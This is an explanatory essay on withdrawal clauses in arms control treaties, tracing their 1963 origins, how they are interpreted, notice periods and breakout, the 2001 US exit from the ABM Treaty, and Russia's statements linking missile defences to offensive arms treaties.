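# New technology and rivals' technical advances as grounds for withdrawing from treaties

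## How can a new technology become a reason to leave a treaty?

A treaty's withdrawal clause sets out when and how a party may lawfully leave. Many arms control treaties have one, and since 1963 negotiators have reused nearly the same wording, which lets a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". According to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the fifth multilateral arms control treaty with such a clause.

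The standard withdrawal clause does not mention technology. But arms control treaties are largely agreements about technology, and the weapons that worry the parties twenty years later may not be the ones they had in mind when they signed. Governments have had to decide whether a new weapon, or a rival's lead, was reason enough to leave a treaty. This question arose in disputes over missile defences, a Russian missile and, in 1938, battleships that governments suspected Japan of building. States that agreed to limit the training of AI models would face the same decision.

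The version of the clause that matters most for these disputes is Article XV of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually known as the ABM Treaty. In it the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's long-range missiles to two sites apiece, with at most 100 interceptors at each. The treaty was to last indefinitely, but Article XV allows a party to withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events related to the subject matter ...". The party must give the other six months' notice, and the notice must state those events.

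### Where the words came from

The wording dates from July 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were in Moscow negotiating the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to Bunn and Timerbaev's *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005), the Western draft would have let a party leave if another party broke the treaty, or if a state outside it set off nuclear explosions that might endanger the first party's security. Both men helped to negotiate the NPT, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which took over the test ban's withdrawal clause. Nielsen and Simpson's *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (2004) lists a third ground that the negotiators discussed, which was explosions that nobody could trace to a particular state.

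Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wanted no withdrawal clause. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, needed one to get the treaty through the Senate. In *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, Harriman reported Gromyko's argument that such a clause would make a bad impression on the public. Gromyko later added that any state could exercise its sovereign right to leave anyway. In answer to the point about sovereignty, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* distinguished the power to abandon a treaty from the right to withdraw under it. A state always has the power when its supreme interests are at stake. It has the right only if another party violates the treaty, international law recognises an exception, or the treaty provides for withdrawal. On that view, the dispute over the clause's wording was about how many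 kinds of withdrawal it would make lawful.

### What each part requires

A party need only "decide" that the conditions hold, so the judgement belongs to the state that wants to leave. When an MP asked which events would qualify under the test ban, the minister, Edward Heath, replied that interpretation "must be a matter for the parties concerned" (Hansard, 1963). *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, a law journal note, relies on the jurist Egon Schwelb, who accepted that states interpret the clause for themselves but held that they must decide in good faith. A state that cited a rival's new weapon without believing in the danger would be acting in bad faith, though outsiders could rarely show it.

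A new technology can become a reason to leave the treaty if it counts as one of the "extraordinary events" that permit withdrawal. The Soviet draft had "extraordinary circumstances". According to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, Harriman objected that this "might be almost anything" and asked the Soviets to refer instead to a nuclear explosion in one of the three banned environments. He also wanted a time limit, so that nobody could leave by citing an explosion long past. Gromyko refused to name either violations or explosions. Bunn and Timerbaev explain that he wanted to avoid any hint at China. Gromyko said, "It is better to use broader language, which would cover explosions."

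American officials worried about how broad the withdrawal clause would be. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18* records George Ball, a senior department official, warning that senators would think the treaty illusory if a party could withdraw from it for reasons unconnected with testing. He added that the Soviets had justified resuming tests in 1961 in roughly the terms they now proposed for the clause.

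Gromyko's compromise tied the events that could justify withdrawal to "the contents of the treaty", according to the State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*. Two days later, the negotiators changed "contents" to "subject matter" and "circumstances" to "events" in the English text but left the Russian unchanged, according to the department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*.

Under Harriman's wording, only an explosion could have released a party from the test ban. A breakthrough in designing warheads without testing them would not have qualified, however alarming. Under the final wording, a government can at least argue that such a breakthrough justifies withdrawal. The English word "events" seems a weak basis for excluding slow technical progress. An event happens on a date, whereas circumstances can build up over years, but the Russian text is equally authentic and its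 word never changed. The final text also omits Harriman's time limit, so nothing in it prevents a party from citing a development that is years old.

Of the requirements for withdrawal, the link to the treaty's subject matter is probably the easiest for outsiders to check. When North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it was leaving the NPT, it cited an American exercise with South Korean forces and the alleged bias of international nuclear inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev judge that neither had to do with the spread of nuclear weapons. New technologies raise harder cases. A new interceptor clearly falls within the subject of the ABM Treaty. Whether a new offensive missile does is debatable, because the treaty's main articles limit only defences, but its preamble connects those limits to the race in offensive arms, and in Article XI the parties undertook to keep negotiating about such arms. A general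 advance in computing that happened to improve missile guidance would be harder still to link to the subject.

The events must also "have jeopardized" supreme interests, whereas fears about technology mostly concern what a rival will be able to do in a few years. According to Nielsen and Simpson, Brazil proposed during the NPT negotiations that a party be allowed to leave over circumstances that "may arise" and that "may affect" its supreme interest, and Nigeria at one point wanted to include developments that were merely likely to do harm. Neither proposal got into the treaty. A government that fears a weapon still in the laboratory therefore has to argue that the prospect already endangers it. The clause does not define "supreme", though the word presumably excludes an ordinary military disadvantage or a lost export market.

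The test ban treaty required three months' notice of withdrawal but no reasons (text in Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1964). Over Romania's objection, the drafters of the NPT added a duty to state the events that prompted the withdrawal, and the ABM Treaty kept it. Nielsen and Simpson think this duty obliges the departing state to present a credible case. In *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, Ahlström examined the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and North Korea's from the NPT in 2003, and concluded that the duty had moderated neither government and that none of their arguments was persuasive.

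The withdrawal clause sets up no body to review a party's claim. Kirgis observed in *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* (2001) that Article XV of the treaty appears to let each party decide for itself whether the conditions for leaving exist.

### Notice period and breakout

The notice period is the time between a party's announcement that it is leaving and its release from the treaty. Lord Hailsham, the British negotiator in 1963, said that without one there would be a danger of sudden withdrawal. A government would want a shorter period if it expected to leave than if it expected others to. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) reports that at a department meeting that year, one official accepted 60 to 90 days and said he would prefer a shorter period. That makes sense for a country that was thinking about Chinese tests and might want to resume its own quickly.

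A notice period protects the remaining party only if the departing one complies with the treaty until the period ends. The danger is breakout, a quick move from apparent compliance to a forbidden capability before others can respond. For example, two states, A and B, might ban a weapon that takes a year to build from scratch, under a treaty with a six-month notice period.

- If A leaves openly, it gives notice on 1 January, keeps to the ban until 1 July and then starts building. B has known since January, and the treaty ends for B on the same day. Both can have the weapon by the following July.
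- If A breaks out, it has secretly stockpiled parts and needs only two months to assemble them. It starts on 1 January without telling anyone, and B discovers the finished weapon on 1 March. If B relies on the withdrawal clause alone, it gives notice that day, waits until 1 September and then needs a year to build. A has had the weapon for eighteen months by the time B catches up.

In the breakout case, the notice period delays only B, the party complying with the treaty. B could act sooner if it could establish a material breach, a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend or end a treaty under general treaty law. The example also shows why the state of the technology matters so much, since A gained its lead by cutting ten months from its building time.

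In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended the notice one day before the three-month waiting period ended. The wait did some good, because talks with the United States that began during it led to a 1994 agreement that restrained North Korea's plutonium production. In 2003, however, North Korea exploited another weakness in the notice requirement. It revived the old notice, claimed that 89 days had already run, and said its withdrawal would take effect the next day.

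### Four ways in which technology enters

A government that cites technology under the withdrawal clause may be doing so because a rival advanced within the treaty's rules, because a rival advanced by breaking them, because a country outside the treaty advanced, or because the government itself wants something the treaty forbids. These cases differ in who is at fault, what the government has to prove, and whether leaving repairs the harm.

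A state may want to leave a treaty because of something a rival did within the rules. In April 2000 the Russian parliament ratified START II, a treaty with the United States on cutting long-range nuclear weapons. *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (Russian Life, 2000) quotes the ratification law, which named American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as an extraordinary event that would entitle Russia to leave START II, although Article XV of the ABM Treaty allowed withdrawal. An event is hard to establish as "extraordinary" when nobody is at fault. The parties to the ABM Treaty expected some technical progress. Article VII permits modernisation, and NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit) notes that they also agreed to discuss limits on any future defences that worked on different physical principles. The departing state has to show that the advance went well beyond what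 it had accepted when it signed. Leaving helps if the treaty prevents a response, for example by capping the defences that would counter a rival's new missile. It does little for a state that is simply behind, and it releases the rival as well.

A state may leave a treaty because it believes a rival's new weapon breaks the rules. The United States announced in February 2019 that it was leaving the INF Treaty, which banned ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, after a long dispute with Russia over a missile that the Americans regarded as a violation. According to Forss's *The breakdown of nuclear arms control and its implications*, Russia responded with an equivalent decision the next day. The case for leaving on this ground depends on proving the violation. The accuser has to show that the weapon exists and that it falls under the ban, which in the INF dispute meant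 arguing about range, and much of the proof may come from intelligence that it does not want to publish. Leaving puts the two sides on an equal footing, but it also makes the offending weapon lawful.

A third country's technical advances can be a reason to leave a treaty. In July 1963 Harriman told Gromyko that the withdrawal clause had to be broad enough to cover China's becoming a nuclear power through its own efforts. In such a case, the other party loses the treaty's protection without having done anything wrong. The evidence concerns a state that has promised nothing and owes no inspections. Leaving does not stop that state and at most permits a response, which in Harriman's account meant new American tests to improve weapons for defence and deterrence. When China did test in 1964, the United States stayed in the treaty. The untraceable explosion on the list of 1963 triggers falls somewhere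 between this case and a rival's cheating, since the injured state cannot tell which of the two it is facing.

A state may want to leave a treaty because the treaty prohibits a technology it wants to develop. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001), Bush complained that the treaty "hinders our Government's ability" to develop protection against missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. Withdrawal fully removes this obstacle, but it is hard to justify under the withdrawal clause, because a promising invention is not an event that has endangered anyone. The state also agreed to the restriction it now objects to. In Article V of the ABM Treaty, both parties promised not to develop, test or deploy sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based defences. A government in this position therefore has to cite another danger.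 The American notice of December 2001, as the Arms Control Association reported, cited countries and groups that were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, which is a third-country argument. Ahlström gives a simpler reason for the exit, that the missile defences the United States planned would have violated the treaty. Both accounts can be true, and which one better explains the withdrawal depends on whether Washington would have wanted to leave without the new threat.

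## Why did the United States leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty?

George W. Bush campaigned for president in 2000 on a promise to build missile defences. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington research institute, they were the main defence issue of his presidency until the attacks of 11 September 2001. So he already wanted missile defences before the attacks to which his government alluded when it left the ABM Treaty that December. The official reasons may still have been sincere, because other countries' missile programmes had worried the US government since at least 1998, and Bush presented the defences as an answer to them.

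### What the treaty banned

The core of the treaty is Article I, in which each side agreed not to defend its national territory against long-range missiles or provide a "base" for such a defence. The treaty made small exceptions for two sites, one protecting the capital and the other a field of missile silos. They had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a regional defence. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site with 100 interceptors.

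Other articles blocked less obvious ways of building a national defence. A launcher could fire only one interceptor at a time and could not have a rapid-reload system, which limited 100 launchers to roughly 100 shots. Neither side could give its anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles, or test them in that role. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outwards, where they would be of little use for guiding interceptors over the interior. Article IX barred both sides from giving such defences to other states or placing them abroad.

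The parties to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* banned mobile, sea-based, air-based and space-based defences to decrease "the pressures of technological change" on the strategic balance, according to the summary that accompanies the treaty's text. The ban covered testing, so a government would break the treaty by testing whether a ship could shoot down a long-range missile, years before it had anything to deploy.

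The reason for limiting missile defences is that even a modest defence helps most when its owner strikes first. Suppose countries A and B have 1,000 warheads each, and A also has 100 interceptors, each of which can stop one warhead. If B attacks first with all its warheads, 900 get through. If A attacks first and destroys 900 of B's warheads on the ground, A can stop the 100 that B has left for retaliation. B therefore has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles in a crisis, and to build more of them in peacetime.

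If neither side has a missile defence, neither can expect to escape retaliation. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction. Penney (2002), in *Is That Legal?*, a law review comment on the American withdrawal, cites the view that any defence good enough to protect major cities would have driven the other side to keep working until it could get through.

This argument assumes two hostile powers with large forces, so it does not apply to a country with five missiles. A hundred interceptors might stop all five while barely affecting a Russian force of thousands of warheads. American supporters of a limited defence reasoned along these lines. According to Kile's chapter *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control* in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2002 yearbook, Russian critics feared that the American system would keep expanding while lack of money kept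 shrinking Russia's nuclear forces.

### The forecast and the launch of 1998

In the late 1990s the Republican majority in Congress thought that the intelligence agencies underestimated the missile threat from hostile smaller states. It set up a commission of nine experts under Donald Rumsfeld, who became Bush's defence secretary in 2001. In the Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary* (1998), dated 15 July, the members agreed that a country with a well-developed industry based on the Soviet Scud missile could fly an intercontinental missile about five years after deciding to do so. They added that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. They judged that Iran could fly such a missile in about five years and that Iraq would need ten. They thought that North Korea's Taepo Dong 2, then in development, might fly within six months of a decision to test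 it.

The claim about warning probably mattered more than the five-year figure. If a rival can start developing missiles in secret, the danger may be close even when nobody has detected a weapon. That reasoning could help a government that later had to show, under the withdrawal clause, that foreign missiles "have jeopardized" its interests already.

American military leaders did not accept the commission's conclusion at first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies* reproduces a letter of 24 August 1998 in which General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the chiefs remained confident of receiving the necessary warning. One week later North Korea launched the Taepo Dong-1, which had three stages rather than the two American intelligence had expected. The rocket failed to put its small satellite into orbit, but the launch made the commission look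 prescient.

In *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, Greg Thielmann, a former official in the State Department's intelligence bureau, examined the forecast on its fifth anniversary. He argued that the report and the launch together created political pressure that eventually led the United States to leave the ABM Treaty. He thought the forecast was plainly wrong. By the summer of 2003, none of the new missile states had flight-tested a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental one.

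He also criticised the intelligence agencies for changing when they considered a missile a threat. They had previously waited until it was operational, but their 1999 estimate counted it from its first flight test, even if that was a test of a space rocket. Missiles still in development were thus counted as threats several years earlier, though the missiles themselves had not changed. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Missile Threat to U.S. ‘Serious,’ Report Warns*, the rocket that failed in 1998 could easily be modified to carry a warhead. Thielmann replied that the North Koreans would first have to build a warhead that could survive re-entry and be steered to a target, and that they had no experience of long-range tests.

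Thielmann had a stake in this dispute, since his old bureau was the only intelligence body that dissented in public. But he was right about the pace. North Korea first tested a missile of intercontinental range in July 2017, nineteen years after the commission reported. A defender of the commission could say that it only estimated how long a missile would take after a decision to build one, and that nobody could date that decision. But that would make the forecast almost impossible to refute, and therefore weak support for leaving a treaty.

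### The 1999 law and Clinton's amendments

Congress passed the *National Missile Defense Act of 1999* by large majorities, and President Bill Clinton signed it on 22 July. The act made it US policy to deploy an effective national defence against "limited ballistic missile attack" as soon as this was "technologically possible". The only other condition was annual funding. The operative section does not mention the ABM Treaty, although Article I of the treaty prohibited a defence of the whole national territory.

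Clinton did not accept that the law settled the matter. According to the Arms Control Association, he said he would decide the following year based on four criteria: technological readiness, the maturity of the threat, cost and arms control. In his *Statement on Signing the National Missile Defense Act of 1999*, he wrote that negotiating amendments to the treaty would be part of the review.

Clinton's government proposed a single site in Alaska with 100 interceptors. The treaty allowed that many interceptors, but not in Alaska. The plan would also have needed looser rules on radars and satellite sensors. Kile reports that Russia would not agree to the changes. Two intercept tests failed in 2000, and Clinton left the decision to his successor. Clinton's government faced the same foreign threat that Bush's government cited a year later, and it responded by asking for an amendment.

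### Tests and talks in 2001

Bush took a different line on the treaty from the start. In a speech on 1 May 2001 he called for a new framework that would let both countries build defences. Kirgis quotes him saying that no treaty "that prohibits us from pursuing promising technology to defend ourselves" served American interests or world peace. According to Kile, the policy changed because officials objected to the treaty's limits on testing and thought it belonged to a hostile relationship that no longer existed.

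The Bush administration also wanted a more extensive defence than Clinton had planned, with several layers that would attack missiles at different stages of flight using sea-based and possibly space-based weapons. A small amendment to the treaty could not have allowed this, because Article V banned both sea-based and space-based defences.

The layered plan had a technical rationale. Clinton's system would have hit warheads in mid-course, after they had separated from their rockets in space, where an attacker can release decoys alongside them. An interceptor that hits the rocket while it is still climbing avoids the decoys, but it has to be close to the launch site, for example on a ship. If this reasoning is right, the treaty blocked the more promising technology and permitted research on the weaker one.

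On 25 October 2001 Rumsfeld announced that the Pentagon had dropped three pieces of missile defence work that might have violated the treaty. Boese reports in *Pentagon Puts Off Missile Defense Testing, Citing ABM Treaty* that two would have used an Aegis radar, a type carried on warships, to track the target and interceptor in a test due on 24 October and to track a satellite launch in November. The third would have used a radar in California that the Pentagon had not designated for missile defence testing. According to the Acronym Institute, Rumsfeld described the treaty as ambiguous on such activities and said he did not want to "get into that debate". He had long predicted that testing would "bump up against" the treaty, and he said it now had.

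The October test was a poor example. The Pentagon had already postponed it on 5 October because it needed more ground checks of the device that collides with the warhead. The Carnegie Endowment's *Missile Test Charade* (2001) pointed out that the ship's radar would only have observed the test, and that no plan for national defence then included such ships. It reported that some experts suspected officials had added the radar to force the treaty issue. When a journalist asked Rumsfeld whether his announcement had been incomplete, he answered, "Well, if it was, I'm sorry."

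Meanwhile, the main programme continued within the treaty's limits. Interceptors hit their targets on 14 July and 3 December 2001, though each target carried a beacon that helped guide the interceptor to its vicinity. The criticism of Rumsfeld's example does not refute his argument, however. A spokesman told Boese that testers had wanted to "see what the radar can do", but the ban on sea-based testing prevented them from finding out. The ban was part of the reason the ship's radar had no role in the national system.

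A more concrete conflict with the treaty was approaching in Alaska, where the Pentagon planned to start building a test site with five interceptor silos at Fort Greely in the spring of 2002. Officials said the silos could also provide an "emergency" defence, which would have been hard to reconcile with Article I. Withdrawal required six months' notice, so a government that wanted to be free of the treaty's limits in Alaska by mid-2002 had to give notice around the end of 2001. This may explain the timing better than any event abroad that autumn.

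Talks with Russia continued until December. President Vladimir Putin said that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty but that the Americans only wanted to discuss leaving it together. Boese, in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, reports that Rumsfeld mentioned a "number of proposals" but admitted spending "the better part of the year" looking for a basis for joint withdrawal. Nobody can know whether Putin would have accepted what his government had refused Clinton. But the American preference for a joint exit suggests that Washington objected to any limits, and would have done so with or without a particular enemy missile.

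### The notice of 13 December 2001

The United States sent its withdrawal note, which the Arms Control Association reprinted, to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The note first cites the right to withdraw, then states that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist and that relations with Russia had become "cooperative rather than adversarial". These changes are background and could hardly have been the extraordinary events justifying withdrawal, since the disappearance of an enemy does not endanger a country's supreme interests.

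In its withdrawal note, the United States wrote that since 1972 a number of "state and non-state entities" had acquired weapons of mass destruction or were trying to, and that some were prepared to use them against the United States, as had "recently been demonstrated". It added that a number of states were developing ballistic missiles, including long-range ones, to deliver such weapons. It said "these events" posed a direct threat to American territory.

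The only technical advances that the withdrawal note treats as events justifying withdrawal are those of third countries, whose missiles were still under development. "As a result", the United States had concluded that it must develop, test and deploy defences for its territory, its forces abroad and its allies. The note does not mention a successful test, a new interceptor or frustration with the testing rules, and it cites no Russian weapon or breach.

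Most of the verbs describe things in progress, except in the phrase "recently been demonstrated", which evidently refers to the attacks of 11 September. Those attacks demonstrated a willingness to kill Americans on a large scale, but the hijackers used airliners, so the attacks gave no evidence about missiles. They also could not have been the original reason for leaving. In October Rumsfeld said that the treaty had been outdated even before the attacks, according to *Rumsfeld Vows Not to Break Missile Treaty* (2001), a Defense Department news story.

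In his public remarks that morning, Bush presented the same elements in a different order. He first complained that the treaty "hinders" missile defence, then cited terrorists and rogue states to explain why that mattered. He did not use the words "extraordinary events" or "supreme interests". Rumsfeld told reporters the same day that leaving would allow the United States to test systems against terrorists and rogue states (Garamone 2001, *Rumsfeld Says ABM Withdrawal Is Right Move*).

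The two versions are compatible, and officials had good reason to word the note as they did, since the withdrawal clause does not allow a state to leave over a promising technology. But the speech explains the decision better, because foreign missile programmes became a reason to leave only once the United States had, or believed it would soon have, a defence that the treaty prohibited.

The note also left out an argument that officials had made in Congress. Kile describes testimony that a hostile state might start a regional war, believing that its few missiles would keep the United States from intervening. On this view, defences would protect American freedom of action. That may well have been the more realistic concern, since a small state that fired a missile at an American city would invite its own destruction. But protecting national territory is much easier to defend as a supreme interest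 than protecting the ability to intervene elsewhere.

### Did the events qualify?

Lawyers were debating withdrawal before the United States gave notice, and they first expected the government to claim a fundamental change of circumstances. This is a ground for exit under general treaty law, separate from any withdrawal clause. Kirgis thought in May 2001 that Bush's speech was preparing such a claim, and he listed the conditions. The change must be fundamental and must concern circumstances that existed when the parties made the treaty. The parties must not have foreseen it. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed.

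That would have been a difficult case to make. The end of Soviet hostility was a fundamental and arguably unforeseen change, but the obligation not to build a national defence was the same in 2001 as in 1972. By August, John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, had indicated that the government might rely on Article XV instead.

The replies published with Kirgis's comments disagreed over whether anyone else could question a state's decision that it had met the conditions of Article XV. André de Hoogh, a lecturer at Groningen, pointed to North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia, Britain and the United States had questioned whether its reasons were extraordinary events, and the Security Council had called on it to reconsider. De Hoogh asked why the most powerful state in the world should escape the same scrutiny. He thought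 a court could rule on the question as a matter of treaty interpretation, although finding one would be hard because the United States had withdrawn its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction.

David Sloss, who had worked on the North Korean case in the American government, remembered it differently. To the best of his recollection, the three governments had reminded North Korea of its duty to give reasons but had not challenged its right to judge its own interests. He concluded that Russia could demand an explanation and apply political pressure but had no legal case. Cédric van Assche, of the Free University of Brussels, objected that a state can judge for itself only if extraordinary events have really occurred, which a court can determine objectively.

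Van Assche and Sloss disagree mainly about how much of the sentence the words "if it decides" govern. Van Assche's argument requires them to cover the danger but not the existence of the events. Sloss's reading is more natural, because the party decides the whole proposition that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. His reading still leaves room for the duty of good faith.

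Rein Müllerson, an international lawyer, discussed an impartial judge in *The ABM Treaty* (2001), but conceded that the idea was hypothetical because the superpowers' arms control agreements provided for none. He pointed to a case that suggests what such a judge might ask. In the 1990s the European Community suspended trade concessions to Yugoslavia because of the war there, although their agreement allowed an exit on six months' notice. The European Court of Justice upheld the suspension in 1998 after asking only whether the Community's assessment was "manifestly erroneous".

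That case concerned changed circumstances, but the test would also suit a withdrawal clause. A judge applying it would allow a government wide discretion and reject only obviously wrong claims. The American note would probably pass, because US intelligence agencies had reported the missile programmes it described, however exaggerated their estimates were.

Boese reports that Senator Joseph Biden did not think the threats cited for withdrawal met the treaty's supreme interests test, but Biden called this a "nice legal argument" and doubted that it would stop the president. Biden and Senator Carl Levin also noted that the Joint Chiefs considered a long-range missile attack the least likely threat to the country. Christol concluded in *International Agreements of Unlimited Duration* that the United States had the legal right to give notice, but doubted that the planned defences would work.

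### Can slow proliferation be an "event"?

A stronger objection to the American note is that the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles is a process, and the parties saw it coming. The ABM Treaty's preamble refers to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then four years old. In 1967 the American government had announced a light missile defence aimed mainly at the small force it expected China to build. The United States had therefore considered the threat from a weaker country with a few missiles when, five years later, it signed a treaty that ruled out a national defence.

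Nothing in the process changed abruptly in late 2001 either. The North Korean launch had taken place three years earlier and the Soviet collapse ten years earlier. Penney notes that the first President Bush, who was in office during the collapse, chose to keep the treaty with modifications rather than withdraw. If gradual and expected developments count as extraordinary events, a party can leave whenever it likes by citing current conditions.

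The best reply is based on the text. The clause requires events to be extraordinary but not unforeseen, whereas the rule on fundamental change explicitly requires the change to be unforeseen. A predictable kind of development can still be extraordinary in its speed or scale. The Russian text supports this reading because its word for "events" is closer to "circumstances".

American practice in 1972 also supports the reply. According to Christol, the United States formally stated when it signed the treaty that its supreme interests would be jeopardised if the two sides failed to agree further limits on strategic arms within five years, and that this would be a basis for withdrawal. Such a failure would not be a sudden event. The Soviet Union signed knowing that the Americans read the clause this way. The five years ended in 1977 without a new agreement, but the parties' joint review that autumn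 found the treaty effective and in no need of amendment, so the United States never tested its reading.

The American withdrawal note would have been stronger if it had named North Korea's 1998 launch, a specific event in which the rocket's third stage surprised American intelligence. The note named no country at all, which made its claims harder to check and presumably spared the government an argument about whether a failed satellite launch three years earlier had endangered the United States.

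The reply is sound on the word "events" but weaker on the requirement that those events "have jeopardized" supreme interests. In December 2001, none of the states the Americans had in mind had a missile that could reach the American mainland. The evidence for how soon they might have one came mainly from the 1998 forecast and later estimates.

### Putin's response

Putin replied on the day of the announcement, and the English text is in Lavrov's *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative* to the United Nations. Putin accepted that the treaty allowed a party to withdraw in "exceptional circumstances" but called the decision mistaken. He said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long had an effective system for overcoming missile defences. His main worry was a "legal vacuum" in arms control, and he wanted a binding agreement to cut each side's warheads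 to between 1,500 and 2,200. The two countries signed a binding agreement in May 2002, with a range of 1,700 to 2,200.

Putin disputed the factual grounds for the American withdrawal but did not claim that it was unlawful. In an interview with the Financial Times that Boese cites, he called the American reasons unconvincing because neither terrorists nor rogue states had strategic missiles or were likely to get them. Kirgis had warned that if Russia acquiesced, the American grounds could become a precedent for leaving other arms control treaties with similar clauses. Similarly, the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, asked on 17 December why other countries should abide by agreements if one did not.

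### What leaving made possible

The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and construction at Fort Greely began the same month. In December 2002 Bush said that the United States would start operating a missile defence in 2004. The Carnegie Endowment found in October 2005 that the Pentagon had still not declared it operational, a year after its own deadline. The force grew slowly, reaching 44 interceptors in the ground by the end of 2017, 40 in Alaska and four in California.

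The United States has deployed fewer than half of the 100 ground-based interceptors that the treaty allowed at one site. The treaty prohibited their location and purpose, but Clinton's proposed amendment would have allowed nearly all of them. For ground-based defence of American territory, withdrawal therefore achieved little that a successful negotiation over the Alaska site would not have.

The test record has not improved much either. The ground-based system had hit its target in three of five intercept tests when Bush gave notice, and in 12 of about 20 by the end of 2023. The comparison is a little unfair because targets in the later tests flew faster and farther, but the system still fails often enough that the military plans to fire several interceptors at each incoming warhead. Its 44 interceptors are therefore enough for perhaps a dozen warheads.

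Withdrawal mattered more for the kinds of defence that Article V had banned outright. In November 2020 an interceptor fired from an American warship destroyed a target of intercontinental range, a test that the treaty would have prohibited. Withdrawal also let the United States develop defences with its allies free of Article IX's restrictions, a benefit Bush emphasised when the withdrawal took effect.

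The largest use the United States has made of its freedom from the treaty is Golden Dome, a planned national missile shield that would include interceptors in orbit. President Donald Trump ordered plans for the shield in January 2025, and in May he put its cost at about $175 billion. That month the Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years. In July Congress approved roughly $24 billion for the project.

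The stated purpose of American missile defences has also changed. In December 2001 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, said they were not directed at Moscow or Beijing. Trump's order called for protection against attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which includes Russia and China.

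## Has Russia treated American missile defences as a reason to leave treaties?

Russia has never given notice under a withdrawal clause because of American missile defences. But in June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, it abandoned START II, which had not entered into force. Moscow also declared in 1991, 2000 and 2010 that American decisions about missile defence could justify leaving a treaty on offensive nuclear arms.

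### How defences can undo a deal on offensive arms

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences because they can weaken a retaliatory strike. That danger grows as countries have fewer offensive missiles, so one country's progress in defence can undermine a deal on offensive arms even if both sides keep within its limits.

Suppose countries A and B have 6,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by A would destroy 90% of B's, leaving 600. If A has 100 interceptors that each stop one warhead, 500 get through. If a treaty cuts both sides to 1,500 warheads and A's attack still destroys 90% of B's, B has 150 left, and A's interceptors let only 50 through. The treaty has cut B's arsenal by three quarters but its retaliation by nine tenths.

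The example makes the defence look more effective than it is, because the American system needs several interceptors for each warhead. Moscow has mostly worried about what the system might become.

In an account published by the PIR Center (2024), a Moscow research institute, the Soviet negotiator Yuri Nazarkin describes Soviet fears that a missile shield would encourage the United States to strike first. The Soviet side therefore offered to cut offensive arms if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for 15 to 20 years. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, it reduced the period to ten years. The Americans offered five years, and another five if ballistic missiles were eliminated by the end. The summit ended without an agreement.

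Such a promise would have suspended the ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause for a decade. START I, which the two countries finished negotiating in 1991, contained no such promise, and the Soviet Union settled for a statement about its own right to leave that treaty.

### The Soviet statement of 1991

START I limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under the treaty's counting rules. On 13 June 1991, seven weeks before the two presidents signed it, American and Soviet diplomats read out statements about its link to the ABM Treaty, which are reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991). The Soviet side declared that START I could be "effective and viable" only if both countries complied with the ABM Treaty "as signed" in 1972. It said the extraordinary events that would permit withdrawal from START I would include either party's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty,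 or a material breach of it. The words "as signed" were presumably a response to the Reagan administration's claim that the ABM Treaty allowed tests of some space-based defences.

The Americans replied that they could not restrict the Soviet right to leave if Moscow believed its supreme interests were in danger. But they denied that the "full exercise" of their own legal rights under the ABM Treaty, including the right to withdraw from it, could be a basis for the Soviets to leave. They called the Soviet position "without legal or military foundation".

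The two parts of this reply are hard to reconcile. If the withdrawing state judges its own supreme interests, the other side's opinion of its grounds has little legal effect. The United States was also in a weak position to deny the link, since it had claimed a similar one when it signed the ABM Treaty. Its objection was more convincing for changes to that treaty that both sides accepted, since these were unlikely to endanger either of them.

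In July 1991 Moscow made a similar statement, declaring that its supreme interests would be in jeopardy if the United States changed its nuclear cooperation with Britain to get round START I. The Soviet Union gave up nothing by making these statements and did not need American consent. The statements made it harder for Washington to claim later that it had not known what Moscow would object to.

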